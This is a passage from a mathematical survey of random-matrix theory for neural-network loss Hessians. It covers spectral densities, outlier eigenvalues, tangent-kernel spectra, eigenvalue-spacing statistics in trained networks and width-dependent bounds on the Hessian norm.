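Either distribution can change the shape of the spectrum. With the logistic loss, ℓ″ is bounded, so the spectrum is too. With the exponential loss and the same data and parameters, ℓ″ is log-normal and the limiting spectrum has no upper bound. Correlated inputs can split the bulk. With d = 800 and N = 6,000, the spectrum had one bulk when the input variances were 1 and 2 for the two halves of the coordinates, and two bulks when they were 1 and 4.

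For logistic regression with identity covariance, a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur curve fits the eigenvalues well by eye, because ℓ″ varies little between examples. Liao and Mahoney warn that changing the loss, the response model or the covariance destroys this fit. A good visual fit in one setting is therefore weak evidence for the independence assumptions behind the law.

The outliers are more surprising. Suppose that all inputs share a mean vector μ and that w = 0, so that ℓ″ is exactly 1/4. One eigenvalue leaves the bulk once the signal strength ρ = |μ|² exceeds √c, where c = d/N. Its position is

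¼(1 + ρ + c(1 + ρ)/ρ).

With d = 512, N = 2,048 and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.591, just above the bulk's upper edge at 0.5625. A mean vector with ρ below 0.5 would produce no eigenvalue above the bulk, even though it is present in every input.

An outlier can also appear when the data have no signal. With μ = 0 and non-zero w, the Hessian of logistic regression can have one isolated eigenvalue below the bulk. Examples with a large component along w have predicted probabilities near 0 or 1, so they contribute little curvature in that direction. For |w| = 2 and unlimited data, the curvature is 0.061 along w and 0.151 in every perpendicular direction. As |w| grows, the gap between the outlier and the bulk widens and then narrows, while the outlier's eigenvector keeps turning towards w.

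A third kind of outlier disappears as d and N grow. In phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a vector from the squares of its inner products with the inputs, the top eigenvalue of a Hessian with d = 800 and N = 6,000 appears isolated. The limiting density in that model has no upper end, so this eigenvalue joins the bulk at larger sizes. An isolated eigenvalue in a measured Hessian can therefore come from structure in the data, the current parameters or the finite size of the matrix.

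The proofs show that outliers are harder to predict than the bulk because the weights ℓ″ depend on the inputs they multiply. With identity covariance and centred inputs, this dependence affects too few directions to change the limiting density, but it can still create an outlier. The theorems require Gaussian inputs, although simulations with binary and heavier-tailed inputs matched the same densities.

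### One hidden layer: the Fisher matrix

A hidden layer makes the entries of J depend on one another through the shared weights. In *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, Pennington and Worah (2018) derived the exact limiting spectrum of the Fisher matrix for Gaussian data and weights, without assuming that G is Wishart. They found that linear networks are worse conditioned than nonlinear ones, meaning their curvatures are more unequal. They also found that the Fisher matrix of a nonlinear network is generically non-degenerate.

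Counting parameters explains much of the difference. A linear network with n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs has 2n² weights, but its outputs depend only on the product of the two weight matrices, which has n² entries. At least half the eigenvalues of G are therefore zero, however many examples there are. With a nonlinear activation, a change in one weight matrix generally can't be cancelled by a change in the other. Pennington and Worah also show that adjusting the activation function can reshape the spectrum so that gradient methods train more efficiently.

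### Many layers at linear width

Fan and Wang study networks with any fixed number of hidden layers, whose widths all grow in proportion to N. They assume the activation function is twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, and is centred and scaled so that E[σ(z)] = 0 and E[σ(z)²] = 1 for a standard Gaussian z. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another but need not have independent entries.

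Their result gives the spectrum of the conjugate kernel, the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer's outputs, one layer at a time. Let b = E[σ′(z)] be the average slope of the activation. Each layer's spectrum comes from the previous one by replacing every eigenvalue λ with (1 − b²) + b²λ and then applying the Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio N/n. The replacement treats the layer as a linear function plus independent noise, which contributes the 1 − b². The map adds the sampling noise of a finite layer. If b = 0, as for a centred cosine, the old eigenvalues drop out and the result is the plain Marchenko–Pastur law, whatever the inputs were.

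The tangent kernel needs one more observation. For one hidden layer, its σ′σ′ term multiplies the input Gram matrix, entry by entry, by an average of σ′(u)σ′(u′). For nearly perpendicular inputs this average is about b² off the diagonal and a = E[σ′(z)²] on it. Hence the kernel has the same limiting spectrum as

(last-layer Gram matrix) + b² (input Gram matrix) + (a − b²) Id.

Deeper networks give a weighted sum of the Gram matrices of all layers plus a multiple of the identity. This multiple bounds the spectrum from below, which sets a minimum speed at which training reduces almost every error pattern.

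Fan and Wang checked the densities on 3,000 Gaussian inputs of dimension 1,000, using a network with five hidden layers of 6,000 units and a scaled arctangent activation. Two thirds of the eigenvalues of the input Gram matrix are zero, because the 3,000 input vectors span at most 1,000 dimensions. For the tangent kernel, the multiple of the identity is about 2.6 and the mean eigenvalue is about 8, so the limiting spectrum has no eigenvalues near zero. Histograms of both kernels agreed closely with the predicted curves.

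The second check used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and five hidden layers of 10,000 units each. Images have large inner products with one another, so Fan and Wang first removed the ten leading principal components. The predictions for both kernels then held. With the components left in, the conjugate kernel still matched its prediction but the tangent kernel did not. They conclude that their approximation for the tangent kernel is sensitive to a few very strong directions in the data. Those directions are the most likely to produce outlier eigenvalues in real data, so the check supports the theory for the bulk of the spectrum on preprocessed images but does not address the sharpness.

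The theorem also bounds the largest eigenvalue of each kernel, whereas Karakida and colleagues find an outlier eigenvalue of the kernel that grows with N. The results differ because centring the activation makes κ₂ zero in a network without biases.

### As many examples as parameters

The linear-width approximation of the σ′σ′ term becomes inaccurate as N approaches the number of parameters, because there are too many small off-diagonal errors to ignore. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Hadamard product of sample covariance matrices* (Abou Assaly and Benigni, 2025) analyses a simplified version in which the two matrices multiplied entry by entry are independent. When N grows in proportion to dn, the spectrum of the product tends to the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio N/(dn).

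That simple law gives an estimate of where one limit takes over from the other. For n = d = 1,000, with the product scaled so that its mean eigenvalue is 1, the linear-width theory predicts that all its eigenvalues equal 1.

| Examples | N/(dn) | Range of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 to 4 |

For a network of this size with 10,000 examples, treating the product as a multiple of the identity therefore gives errors of about 20% in some of its eigenvalues.

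In the real tangent kernel the two factors are not independent, since both contain the inputs. Benigni and Paquette handle this for one hidden layer with Gaussian first-layer weights and inputs with independent entries. They split the slope of the activation into three pieces,

σ′(u) = E[σ′(z)] + αu + ψ(u), with α = E[zσ′(z)],

where ψ contains everything that is neither constant nor linear. The constant piece has low rank, so it can produce outliers but cannot affect the bulk. They prove that replacing the argument of ψ by independent Gaussian noise does not change the limiting density. The kernel then becomes the Gram matrix of N random vectors in dn dimensions, and its limiting spectrum is the Marchenko–Pastur map, with ratio N/(dn), of the spectrum of those vectors' covariance matrix.

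When every output weight is 1 or −1, that covariance spectrum has an explicit form: the distribution of α²χ + β², where β² = E[ψ(z)²]. For n ≤ d, let s₁, …, sₙ be the singular values of the first weight matrix divided by √d. Then χ is

- sᵢ² + sⱼ², for a share n/2d of the directions,
- sᵢ² alone, for a share 1 − n/d,
- and zero, for a share n/2d.

The zeros arise for the same reason as in the linear network. With the activation σ(u) = u²/2, the slope is σ′(u) = u, so α = 1 and β = 0. If n = d, half of the d² directions have zero variance. The network's output depends on the first-layer weights only through a symmetric d × d matrix, which has about d²/2 free entries, so moving the weights along half of the directions leaves every output unchanged. An activation with β > 0 removes these zeros. For σ(u) = ½ min(u, 0)², which Benigni and Paquette plot, α² is 0.25 and β² is 0.09, so no direction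 has a variance below 0.09.

For general output weights the limit still exists, but the theorem describes it less explicitly, through its moments. The theorem requires an activation whose slope has no jumps, which excludes ReLU. It does not determine where the outliers lie. There may be enough of them to form a separate small bulk, a possibility that Benigni and Paquette leave for later work.

### Blocks of the Hessian as the number of classes grows

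Spectral laws can also describe parts of the Hessian. The parameters can be grouped so that each hidden unit's incoming weights form one block and each output's incoming weights form another. Experiments have long shown that the Hessian's diagonal blocks are then much larger in magnitude than the others. Collobert attributed this in 2004 to the cross-entropy loss. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, trace it to the number of classes C and find the same pattern with squared loss.

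Dong and colleagues study random ReLU networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and Gaussian inputs. The input dimension d and the number of examples N go to infinity first, at a fixed ratio γ = d/N, and C goes to infinity afterwards. Each block of the Hessian has the form XΛXᵀ/N, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of weights on the examples. The weights depend on the inputs, so the classical Marchenko–Pastur theorem does not apply directly. Dong and colleagues gradually replace the inputs inside Λ with an independent copy and show that the block's limiting spectrum stays the same throughout. The second moment of that spectrum then gives the block's Frobenius norm.

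With squared loss, the block for hidden units i and j is Σ_c v_{ci}v_{cj} times an average of xxᵀ over the examples that activate both units, where v_{ci} is the weight from unit i to output c. For i = j the terms are all positive and the sum grows like C. For i ≠ j the signs are random and the sum grows like √C. Their limits imply that the ratio of an off-diagonal to a diagonal norm, in root mean square, is approximately

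√((1 + 4γ)/(4(1 + 2γ)C)).

At γ = 1, this ratio is 0.20 for ten classes and 0.065 for a hundred. With cross-entropy, the ratio also falls like 1/√C in the hidden layer, but like 1/C in the output layer. With squared loss, the output layer's off-diagonal blocks are exactly zero.

These are blocks of G. With the second derivative of ReLU set to zero, R has nonzero entries only between the hidden and output weights, and the theorems do not cover that part of the matrix. In experiments with cross-entropy, Dong and colleagues saw a striped pattern there at initialisation that faded during training.

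The order of the limits matters for wide networks. A hidden layer of n units has n − 1 off-diagonal blocks for every diagonal one. With squared loss and γ = 1, the squared entries of the off-diagonal blocks add up to about 0.42(n − 1)/C times those of the diagonal blocks. For n = 1,000 and ten classes, the off-diagonal total is about 42 times larger, even though each off-diagonal block is small. With the same n and the 32,000 output tokens of the language model Llama 2, it would be about 1.3% of the diagonal total. The spectrum of the hidden-layer part is therefore close to the combined spectra of its diagonal blocks only if C is much larger than n. If n goes to infinity with C fixed, the off-diagonal blocks dominate.

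## Which spectral laws survive comparison with trained networks

The laws derived so far assume random weights or matrices with independent entries. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so these laws have to be checked against measurements of trained networks. The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws describe the mean density, which gives the share of eigenvalues in each interval, and both fit trained networks badly. Random-matrix predictions for local statistics, which describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues after the average gap is rescaled to 1, fit much better, although some of the evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

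### The densities of image classifiers

Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, tested both densities on VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, two convolutional networks trained on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. VGG-16 has about 15.3 million parameters, so its Hessian H is too large to store, but the Lanczos algorithm can estimate the spectrum using only products of H with vectors. It starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies by H, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After m steps, the coefficients form an m × m matrix whose eigenvalues serve as sample points of the spectrum, with weights that reproduce its first moments. The method finds the extreme eigenvalues well but can't separate neighbouring eigenvalues inside the bulk.

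The measured Hessian spectra had a sharp peak at zero, an asymmetric bulk and outliers on both sides, none of which a semicircle has. After the Hessian was split, the residual part R did not match a semicircle either. On a logarithmic scale, R's spectrum peaked at zero and fell off steeply, with some outliers of its own, whereas a semicircle is nearly flat and then stops abruptly.

For the Gauss–Newton part G, the clearest mismatch is that the measured spectrum lacks a gap predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Counting 100 outputs on each of 50,000 training images gives a ratio of parameters to outputs of about 3.1. At that ratio, the law puts two thirds of the eigenvalues at exactly zero and none between zero and 0.56 times the mean. In the measured spectrum, most of the remaining eigenvalues crowded around zero. Finite size cannot explain this, because the proven errors of both laws shrink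 at least as fast as P^(−1/4) when the ratio is away from 1, and P^(−1/4) is about 0.016 for this network.

These mismatches undermine Pennington and Bahri's formula for the critical loss, which uses both densities. They do not rule out the more general Marchenko–Pastur map, because the lower edge can lie very close to zero if the covariance eigenvalues that enter the map decay as a power law.

R also matters later in training than many analyses assume. Granziol trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻³. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue was still below −0.004. G alone cannot produce a negative eigenvalue, so R had not vanished.

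Granziol proposes two alternatives that fit better by eye. One is a product of l independent Gaussian matrices, with density proportional to |λ|^(−2+2/l), which matched the residual part closely. But that formula gives the density of complex eigenvalues over a disc. A Hessian's eigenvalues are real, and on the real line the formula's integral diverges at zero for l ≥ 2. The fit therefore supports a steep peak at zero but gives little evidence for or against the product model.

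The other alternative is a sparse matrix with only a few non-zero entries per row. In sampled rows of the VGG-16 Hessian, only about 8% of the entries were smaller than 10⁻⁸, so the Hessian is far from sparse in this sense. Granziol concludes that sparsity is relevant but not sufficient.

### Power laws and transformers

Another candidate for the density is a power law. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) tested about 1,000 top eigenvalues of small convolutional networks. The test rejected a power law at random initialisation but not after training. The infinite-width ReLU kernel, by contrast, has a power-law tail before any training. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports power laws in trained convolutional networks and large language models. In the language models, the power-law structure predicted generalisation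 during training, while the usual sharpness measures were nearly useless.

Language models are transformers, a different architecture from the image classifiers above, and their size makes numerical error a serious problem. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) approximates each product Hv from the difference between two gradients, taken a small step ε forwards and backwards along v. For Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With ε = 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a random-looking spectrum can be an artefact of the step size.

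They also found that using 30 times more data barely changed the Pythia-160M spectrum. Independent sampling noise would have shrunk by a factor of about 5.5, so most of the measured spread must have another source. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) varied the data for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and describes the spectra as consistent with a semicircle plus outliers. Nearly all the candidate models predict a bulk with outliers, so this result only weakly supports the semicircle.

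Larger models have been tested more coarsely. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, applied the Lanczos method to a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Granziol and Juarev applied it to OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, but with only ten steps. A ten-step run gives at most ten sample points, which is enough to reveal large negative eigenvalues but not the shape of the bulk.

Granziol and Juarev also tested block structure. In a 28-layer Qwen model, ignoring the curvature between layers gave an average relative error of 0.94 in the Hessian-vector product Hv, so the spectra of the individual layers are a poor guide to the spectrum of the whole Hessian.

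### The spacing between neighbours

Physicists found long ago that the energy levels of heavy nuclei also lack a semicircular density, but the gaps between them closely match random-matrix theory.

The reference model is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE). It consists of symmetric matrices with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero, whose variance is twice as large on the diagonal as off it. Rotating the coordinates leaves this distribution unchanged. For a 2 × 2 matrix [[a, c],[c, d]], the gap between the eigenvalues is

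√((a − d)² + 4c²).

The gap closes only if a − d and c are both zero, so very small gaps are rare. In the GOE, a − d and 2c are independent Gaussians with the same variance. Rescaling the mean gap to 1 then gives the Wigner surmise,

p(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

The surmise is exact for 2 × 2 matrices and very accurate for neighbouring eigenvalues in large ones. Gaps between independent random points follow the Poisson spacing law p(s) = e⁻ˢ, under which 9.5% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 0.8% under the surmise.

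Many kinds of symmetric random matrix follow the surmise whatever their eigenvalue density, but not all do. In the two-layer linear model, R has n eigenvalues at exactly r/√n, so the spacings between them are zero.

Testing the surmise requires removing the effect of the density, a step called unfolding. It replaces each eigenvalue by its expected rank in the spectrum, so that gaps in crowded and empty regions become comparable. The expected ranks have to come from many similar matrices. A simpler statistic is the ratio r of two consecutive gaps, because the local density cancels. For the GOE its density is approximately

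27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)).

Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, made both measurements. They needed every eigenvalue exactly, which limited them to about 20,000 parameters. Their models included

- softmax regression on MNIST, with 7,850 parameters,
- fully connected networks on MNIST, the largest with three hidden layers and 20,060 parameters,
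- a single trained layer on CIFAR-10 features from the image network ResNet-34,
- a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10,
- and a regression network for bicycle rentals, with 13 input features and squared loss.

They computed Hessians on batches of 64 examples and, for some models, on whole data sets. To unfold the spectra, they estimated the expected ranks from two thirds of the batches and tested the remaining third. The eigenvalue gaps and their ratios agreed closely with the GOE for every model, although the spectral densities were far from semicircular. Neither training nor the choice between training and test data made a visible difference.

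### Rounding errors among the gaps

The batch results depend on how one treats eigenvalues that should be zero. The surmise fit only after Baskerville and colleagues dropped eigenvalues smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in size, which removed 29% to 40% of each spectrum for the largest MNIST network. But double-precision arithmetic has relative errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, so rounding can leave some eigenvalues that should be zero above this cut-off.

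The first layer of that network has ten units, each with 785 incoming parameters including the bias. On a batch of 64 images, the network's outputs depend on at most 64 linear combinations of each unit's incoming parameters, which leaves at least 721 independent combinations with no effect. At least 7,210 of the 20,060 eigenvalues, or 36%, are therefore exactly zero. In a batch where only 29% of the eigenvalues fell below the cut-off, the remaining zeros entered the statistics as rounding noise.

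The layer on ResNet-34 features is a more extreme case. With 512 features and ten classes, it has 5,130 parameters, but its Hessian on a batch of 64 has at most 576 non-zero eigenvalues. The paper reports GOE gaps for this layer even without a cut-off, so most of those gaps must be between eigenvalues that differ from zero only by rounding error, and these gaps evidently follow the surmise too. The ratios measured on whole data sets are better evidence, because a much smaller share of those eigenvalues is exactly zero.

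Weight matrices are similarly insensitive to training. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026), the average spacing ratio stayed near 0.53, the GOE value, from initialisation to the end of training. It was the same for real and shuffled labels, so it could not distinguish learning from memorising. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) also finds that the eigenvalues repel one another, with a gap distribution whose shape is universal but whose scale depends on the learning rate, batch size, model and data.

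### Outliers and the batch size

Universal eigenvectors lead to a prediction about outliers. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* models the Hessian on a batch of b examples as

H_b = A + tX.

Here A is the Hessian of the expected loss, X is random noise from the choice of examples, and t is a factor that shrinks as b grows. A has a fixed number of outliers, and most of its other eigenvalues are zero. X can have almost any spectral density, but its eigenvectors must have no preferred direction. The paper assumes this property, known as quantum unique ergodicity, and proves that the spectral density of H_b is then the free sum of the densities of A and tX.

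The rule for free addition then locates the outliers. At equal values of g, the point x for H_b equals the point for A plus k(g) for the noise. An outlier of A at θ therefore moves to

λ = θ + t k_X(t g_A(θ)),

where g_A(θ) is the average of 1/(θ − a) over the bulk eigenvalues a of A. If nearly all of these are zero, g_A(θ) is close to 1/θ. The first two terms of k_X(g) are M + Vg, where M and V are the mean and variance of the eigenvalues of X. For large outliers this gives

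λ ≈ θ + tM + t²V/θ.

Perturbation theory gives the same terms. The outlier's eigenvector overlaps all eigenvectors of X about equally, so the first-order shift is t times the average eigenvalue of X, and the second-order shift depends on the variance of those eigenvalues.

Averaging b independent examples suggests t = b^(−1/2). Suppose the noise has a semicircular density with M = 0 and V = 400, and A has outliers at 10 and 5.

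| Batch size | Edge of the bulk | Outlier from θ = 10 | Outlier from θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 12.5 | merges with the bulk |
| 64 | 5 | 10.6 | 6.25 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 10.2 | 5.31 |
| 1,024 | 1.25 | 10.04 | 5.08 |

Small batches raise every positive outlier, and the smaller outliers rise more. An outlier separates from the bulk only if the batch size b exceeds V/θ², which is 4 for the larger outlier and 16 for the smaller. Sharpness measured on a batch of 16 examples would be 25% too high. Granziol derived the special case of GOE noise in 2020, and the later model extends it to other densities.

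### How well the outlier formula fitted

The 2022 paper tested the formula on a VGG-16 and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, and on a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. It measured the five largest eigenvalues over a range of batch sizes, averaging over ten batches of each size. It fitted the formula separately at each epoch, using nine free parameters: the five values of θ, M, V, a correction for the bulk of A, and the exponent of b.

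At initialisation the fits were excellent for all three networks. The residual network's fits worsened early in training but were good again by epoch 250. The VGG-16 fits were reasonable until about epoch 225 but had failed almost completely by epoch 300. The MNIST network's fits were already poor after one epoch. The paper suggests that the fits are best for residual networks because their loss surfaces are smoother, but it does not test this.

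A failed fit does not show whether the wrong assumption is the scaling with b, the near-zero bulk of A or the eigenvectors of X. The fitted M is also hard to explain. It should be zero, because the Hessian on a random batch equals A on average and the trace of the noise therefore averages to zero. The fitted M started near zero but generally grew during training, so something other than the mean of the noise must be producing that term. The paper is also inconsistent about the exponent, reporting that the best value is generally not 1/2 and later that 1/2 gives roughly the best fit.

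### What the universal laws leave free

The surmise has no adjustable parameter, but it constrains very little. Baskerville and colleagues illustrate this with simulated Hessians of random Gaussian functions, where different choices of function gave very different eigenvalue histograms but indistinguishable spacing ratios. Before outliers or zeros are added, each of these matrices is a rescaled GOE matrix plus a random multiple of the identity. Rescaling or shifting all the eigenvalues together doesn't change the ratios of the gaps between them, so the ratios had to agree.

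The outlier formula constrains more, because the same M and V must fit all the outliers at every batch size. But the number of outliers, their positions in A and the density of the noise are inputs to the model. The width of the bulk follows from V and b, and V must be fitted. Neither law explains the separate clusters that Arjevani cites in criticising random-matrix accounts.

Neither law includes the number of units per layer, n, and the noise model fails in the fixed-data limit. The model requires noise that spreads over all P directions, but in a very wide network with few examples, the noise in G lies in the span of a few gradients. In the earlier ReLU example with two inputs, the top eigenvalue of G is 0.736. On a batch of one input, G has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1, so the outlier rises by 0.264 however wide the network is. The variance V for G is only about 0.39/P, so the formula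 predicts a shift that vanishes as the network grows. The tangent kernel gives the right answer here, using the block of the Gram matrix for the batch.

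## Upper bounds on the Hessian norm: the power of the width and the constants

Unlike the universal laws, upper bounds on the spectral norm depend on the width. For a smooth network of width n in the NTK parametrisation, the Hessian of the output has norm at most c/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where c depends on the depth and the size of the weights. The power of n is the best possible, but the published values of c are so large that the bound rules out almost nothing at ordinary widths.

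Let H_f be the Hessian of the output at one input. The residual part R is an average of these matrices, weighted by ℓ′, so its norm is at most the largest ‖H_f‖ on the training set times the average of |ℓ′|. The top eigenvalue of the full Hessian lies within ‖R‖ of the top eigenvalue of G. In this section, L is the number of hidden layers, so a network has L + 1 layers of weights.

### Curvature of the output and drift of the kernel

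Suppose that ‖H_f‖ is at most ε everywhere within distance R₀ of the starting weights. The output then differs from its linear approximation by at most ½εR₀², as Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out. The gradient changes by at most εR₀, because H_f is the derivative of the gradient. The tangent kernel is an inner product of two gradients, and Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show that it changes by at most

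εR₀(‖∇f(x)‖ + ‖∇f(x′)‖),

with one gradient taken at the starting weights and the other at the new ones. If the gradients are of order one, the drift is of order εR₀. Liu and colleagues also prove that a network whose kernel is exactly constant must be exactly linear in its parameters.

In the two-layer linear model, f = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, both estimates are exact. The Hessian norm ‖H_f‖ is 1/√n at every point, and the gradient norm is about √2. With n = 10,000 and R₀ = 1, the kernel can increase from 2 to about 2.028 if all the weights grow by the same factor.

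Training takes a different direction. If gradient descent with very small steps brings the output from 1 to a target of 0, the weights move about 0.7 and the kernel changes by about 1/n, or 0.0001. The estimate for that distance allows a change of 0.02. A bound on the norm covers every direction, so it can greatly overstate how much the kernel changes during training.

R₀ does not shrink as the network gets wider. To change the output by a given amount, the weights must move a distance of at least that amount divided by the largest gradient norm, which is of order one. Each weight moves by only about 1/√n, but there are enough weights to keep the total distance constant. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the kernel stays constant because the curvature vanishes over a ball of fixed radius, and they reject the common explanation that the weights barely move.

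### One hidden layer

The simplest case has a scalar input x, trainable weights wᵢ and fixed output weights vᵢ = ±1:

f = (1/√n) Σ vᵢσ(wᵢx).

Each weight affects only its own unit, so all mixed second derivatives are zero and H_f is diagonal, with entries

(1/√n) vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x².

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. If β is the maximum of |σ″|, the Hessian's norm is at most βx²/√n. For tanh, β = 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. At x = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0077. It is nearly exact because some of the 10,000 random weights lie very close to the point where |σ″| peaks. The gradient of the same network has length 0.68 at any large width.

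First and second derivatives scale differently because they combine the units in different ways. The derivative of the output with respect to the i-th unit's activation is vᵢ/√n. The squared length of the gradient adds n squares of this size, so it stays of order one. The curvature along a unit vector u is instead

Σ (vᵢ/√n) σ″(wᵢx)x²uᵢ²,

and the uᵢ² add up to one. This is a weighted average of n small numbers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The gradient thus depends on the Euclidean norm of the vector with entries vᵢ/√n, which is 1, and the Hessian on its maximum norm, which is 1/√n.

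### Deeper networks

In a deeper network H_f is no longer diagonal, but the same gap between the two norms makes it small. Let αˡ be the vector of activations in hidden layer l, and take one parameter in layer j and another in layer k, with j ≤ k. When both parameters change, their effects interact in layer k or in some layer above it. Each such layer l contributes to H_f the sum, over its units i, of ∂f/∂αᵢˡ times the unit's second-order response to the two changes. By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at most the largest |∂f/∂αᵢˡ| times the sum of the absolute responses.

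The total response does not grow with width. If p and q are the changes from the layer below, the part due to σ″ is at most (β/n) Σ |(Wp)ᵢ(Wq)ᵢ|, which is at most β‖W‖²‖p‖‖q‖/n. A random n × n weight matrix has a norm of about 2√n, so this bound is about 4β‖p‖‖q‖, which does not depend on n when ‖p‖ and ‖q‖ are fixed.

The derivatives ∂f/∂αᵢˡ are small because each is a sum of many random terms with both signs. At initialisation, the n derivatives of a layer have a Euclidean norm of order one, and the largest is of order 1/√n, up to a factor that grows like √(log n). With 10,000 Gaussian output weights, the largest derivative is about 0.04. Liu and colleagues show that moving the weights a fixed distance changes the vector of these derivatives by no more than about 1/√n in Euclidean norm, so no single entry can change by more than that.

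Their general inequality is

‖H_f‖ ≤ C₁ q₂ q_∞ + C₂ q₁/√n,

with C₁ = L³Λ²ᴸ + L²Λᴸ + L and C₂ = LΛᴸ. Here q_∞ is the largest |∂f/∂αᵢˡ| in any layer, q₂ bounds the total second-order response, q₁ bounds a layer's response to its own weights, and Λ is the most by which one layer can magnify a change in its input. The last term comes from pairs that include an output weight.

The formula in the published proof keeps only the part with σ″ and leaves out one term. A unit receives a product of weights and activations from the layer below, so the mixed derivative with respect to the two is nonzero even when σ is linear. Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, include the missing term and show that it adds at most 1 to the total response when slopes are at most 1, so the order remains 1/√n.

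The theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also covers convolutional networks, with the number of channels as the width, and residual networks, whose skip connections add an identity matrix to the first derivatives and nothing to the second. If the hidden layers differ in width, the bound depends on the narrowest one. In the standard parametrisation, the norm grows like √n instead of shrinking, but the weights move only about 1/√n, and the relative drift of the kernel is unchanged.

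### Non-linear outputs and narrow layers

Width alone does not make a network nearly linear. Suppose that a smooth function φ acts on the output, giving g = φ(f). Then

H_g = φ′(f) H_f + φ″(f) ∇f∇fᵀ.

The first term shrinks like 1/√n. The second has one non-zero eigenvalue, φ″(f)‖∇f‖², which stays of order one. This is the same split as H = G + R, with φ in place of the loss. The network is therefore nearly linear if we count the softmax function as part of the loss but not if we count it as part of the network, although the Hessian of the loss is the same in both cases.

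Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 one-dimensional points in three classes and networks of 30 to a million ReLU units. They trained each network with cross-entropy and computed its kernel before and after the softmax, using the same weights. The kernel before the softmax changed less as the width grew, while the kernel after it changed substantially at every width. Training still converged because convergence requires the kernel to be well-conditioned, not constant.

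A narrow hidden layer has the same effect as a non-linear output. If all the information passes through a single number u between two wide parts of the network, then f = F(u). The lower part, which computes u, has a gradient of order one and very little curvature. The upper part, F, is non-linear, and its second derivative F″(u) is also of order one because it is a sum of n random terms divided by √n. The Hessian then contains the term F″(u) ∇u∇uᵀ.

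Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Hessian norm of such a network, with the activation z²/2 in the wide layers, but do not give its constant. At initialisation, for an input of 1, ‖∇u‖² tends to 1.75 and F″ to a Gaussian with standard deviation √3, so the norm is at least about 2 in half of all random networks, however wide the other layers are. In their experiment, the narrow layer had between 3 and 1,000 units and the other two hidden layers had 10,000. The relative change of the kernel during training fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

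### A matching lower bound

No better proof can replace 1/√n with a smaller power. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to at most its rank times its squared spectral norm, so

‖H_f‖² ≥ Tr(H_f²)/rank(H_f).

The rank of H_f is at most 2Ln, and the trace of its square tends to the positive constant Υ(x, x). The norm is therefore asymptotically at least √(Υ(x, x)/(2Ln)). The same argument gives the earlier lower bound of order 1/√n for R.

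For the two-layer linear model, Υ = 2 and L = 1, so the lower bound is 1/√n, which equals the exact norm. For the tanh network with fixed output weights, the rank is at most n and the trace tends to the average of σ″(z)² over a standard Gaussian z, about 0.30. The lower bound is therefore 0.55/√n, while the true norm is 0.77/√n.

The argument does not rule out logarithmic factors, and they do occur in some networks. If the output weights of the tanh network are Gaussian instead of ±1, the largest diagonal entry of H_f scales with the largest of n Gaussian numbers, so the norm decreases like √(log n)/√n. Linear networks have no such diagonal entries, and their norm has no logarithmic factor.

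Liu and colleagues measured the drift of the kernel, and Banerjee and colleagues measured the length of the average gradient, but neither group measured the Hessian norm itself. An upper bound can be compared directly with the norm for the three-layer linear network f = (1/n)aᵀWb, whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue in absolute value of (1 + √2)/√n. The Hessian has three distinct blocks, which pair a with b, a with W, and b with W, and their norms are 2/√n, 1/√n and 1/√n respectively. Placing these norms in a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and taking its largest eigenvalue gives an upper bound of (1 + √3)/√n.

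| Width n | Lower bound from the rank | Exact norm | Bound from the three blocks | General inequality of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 6 |

The bound in the last column uses typical values of q₁, q₂ and q_∞ for this network and Λ = 2, which give C₁ = 146. It is still about 200 times too large at every width, and its logarithm makes it slightly looser as n grows. The three-block bound is only 13% too large. The general inequality therefore has the right power of n, and nearly all the excess comes from how it combines the layers.

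### What the printed constant amounts to

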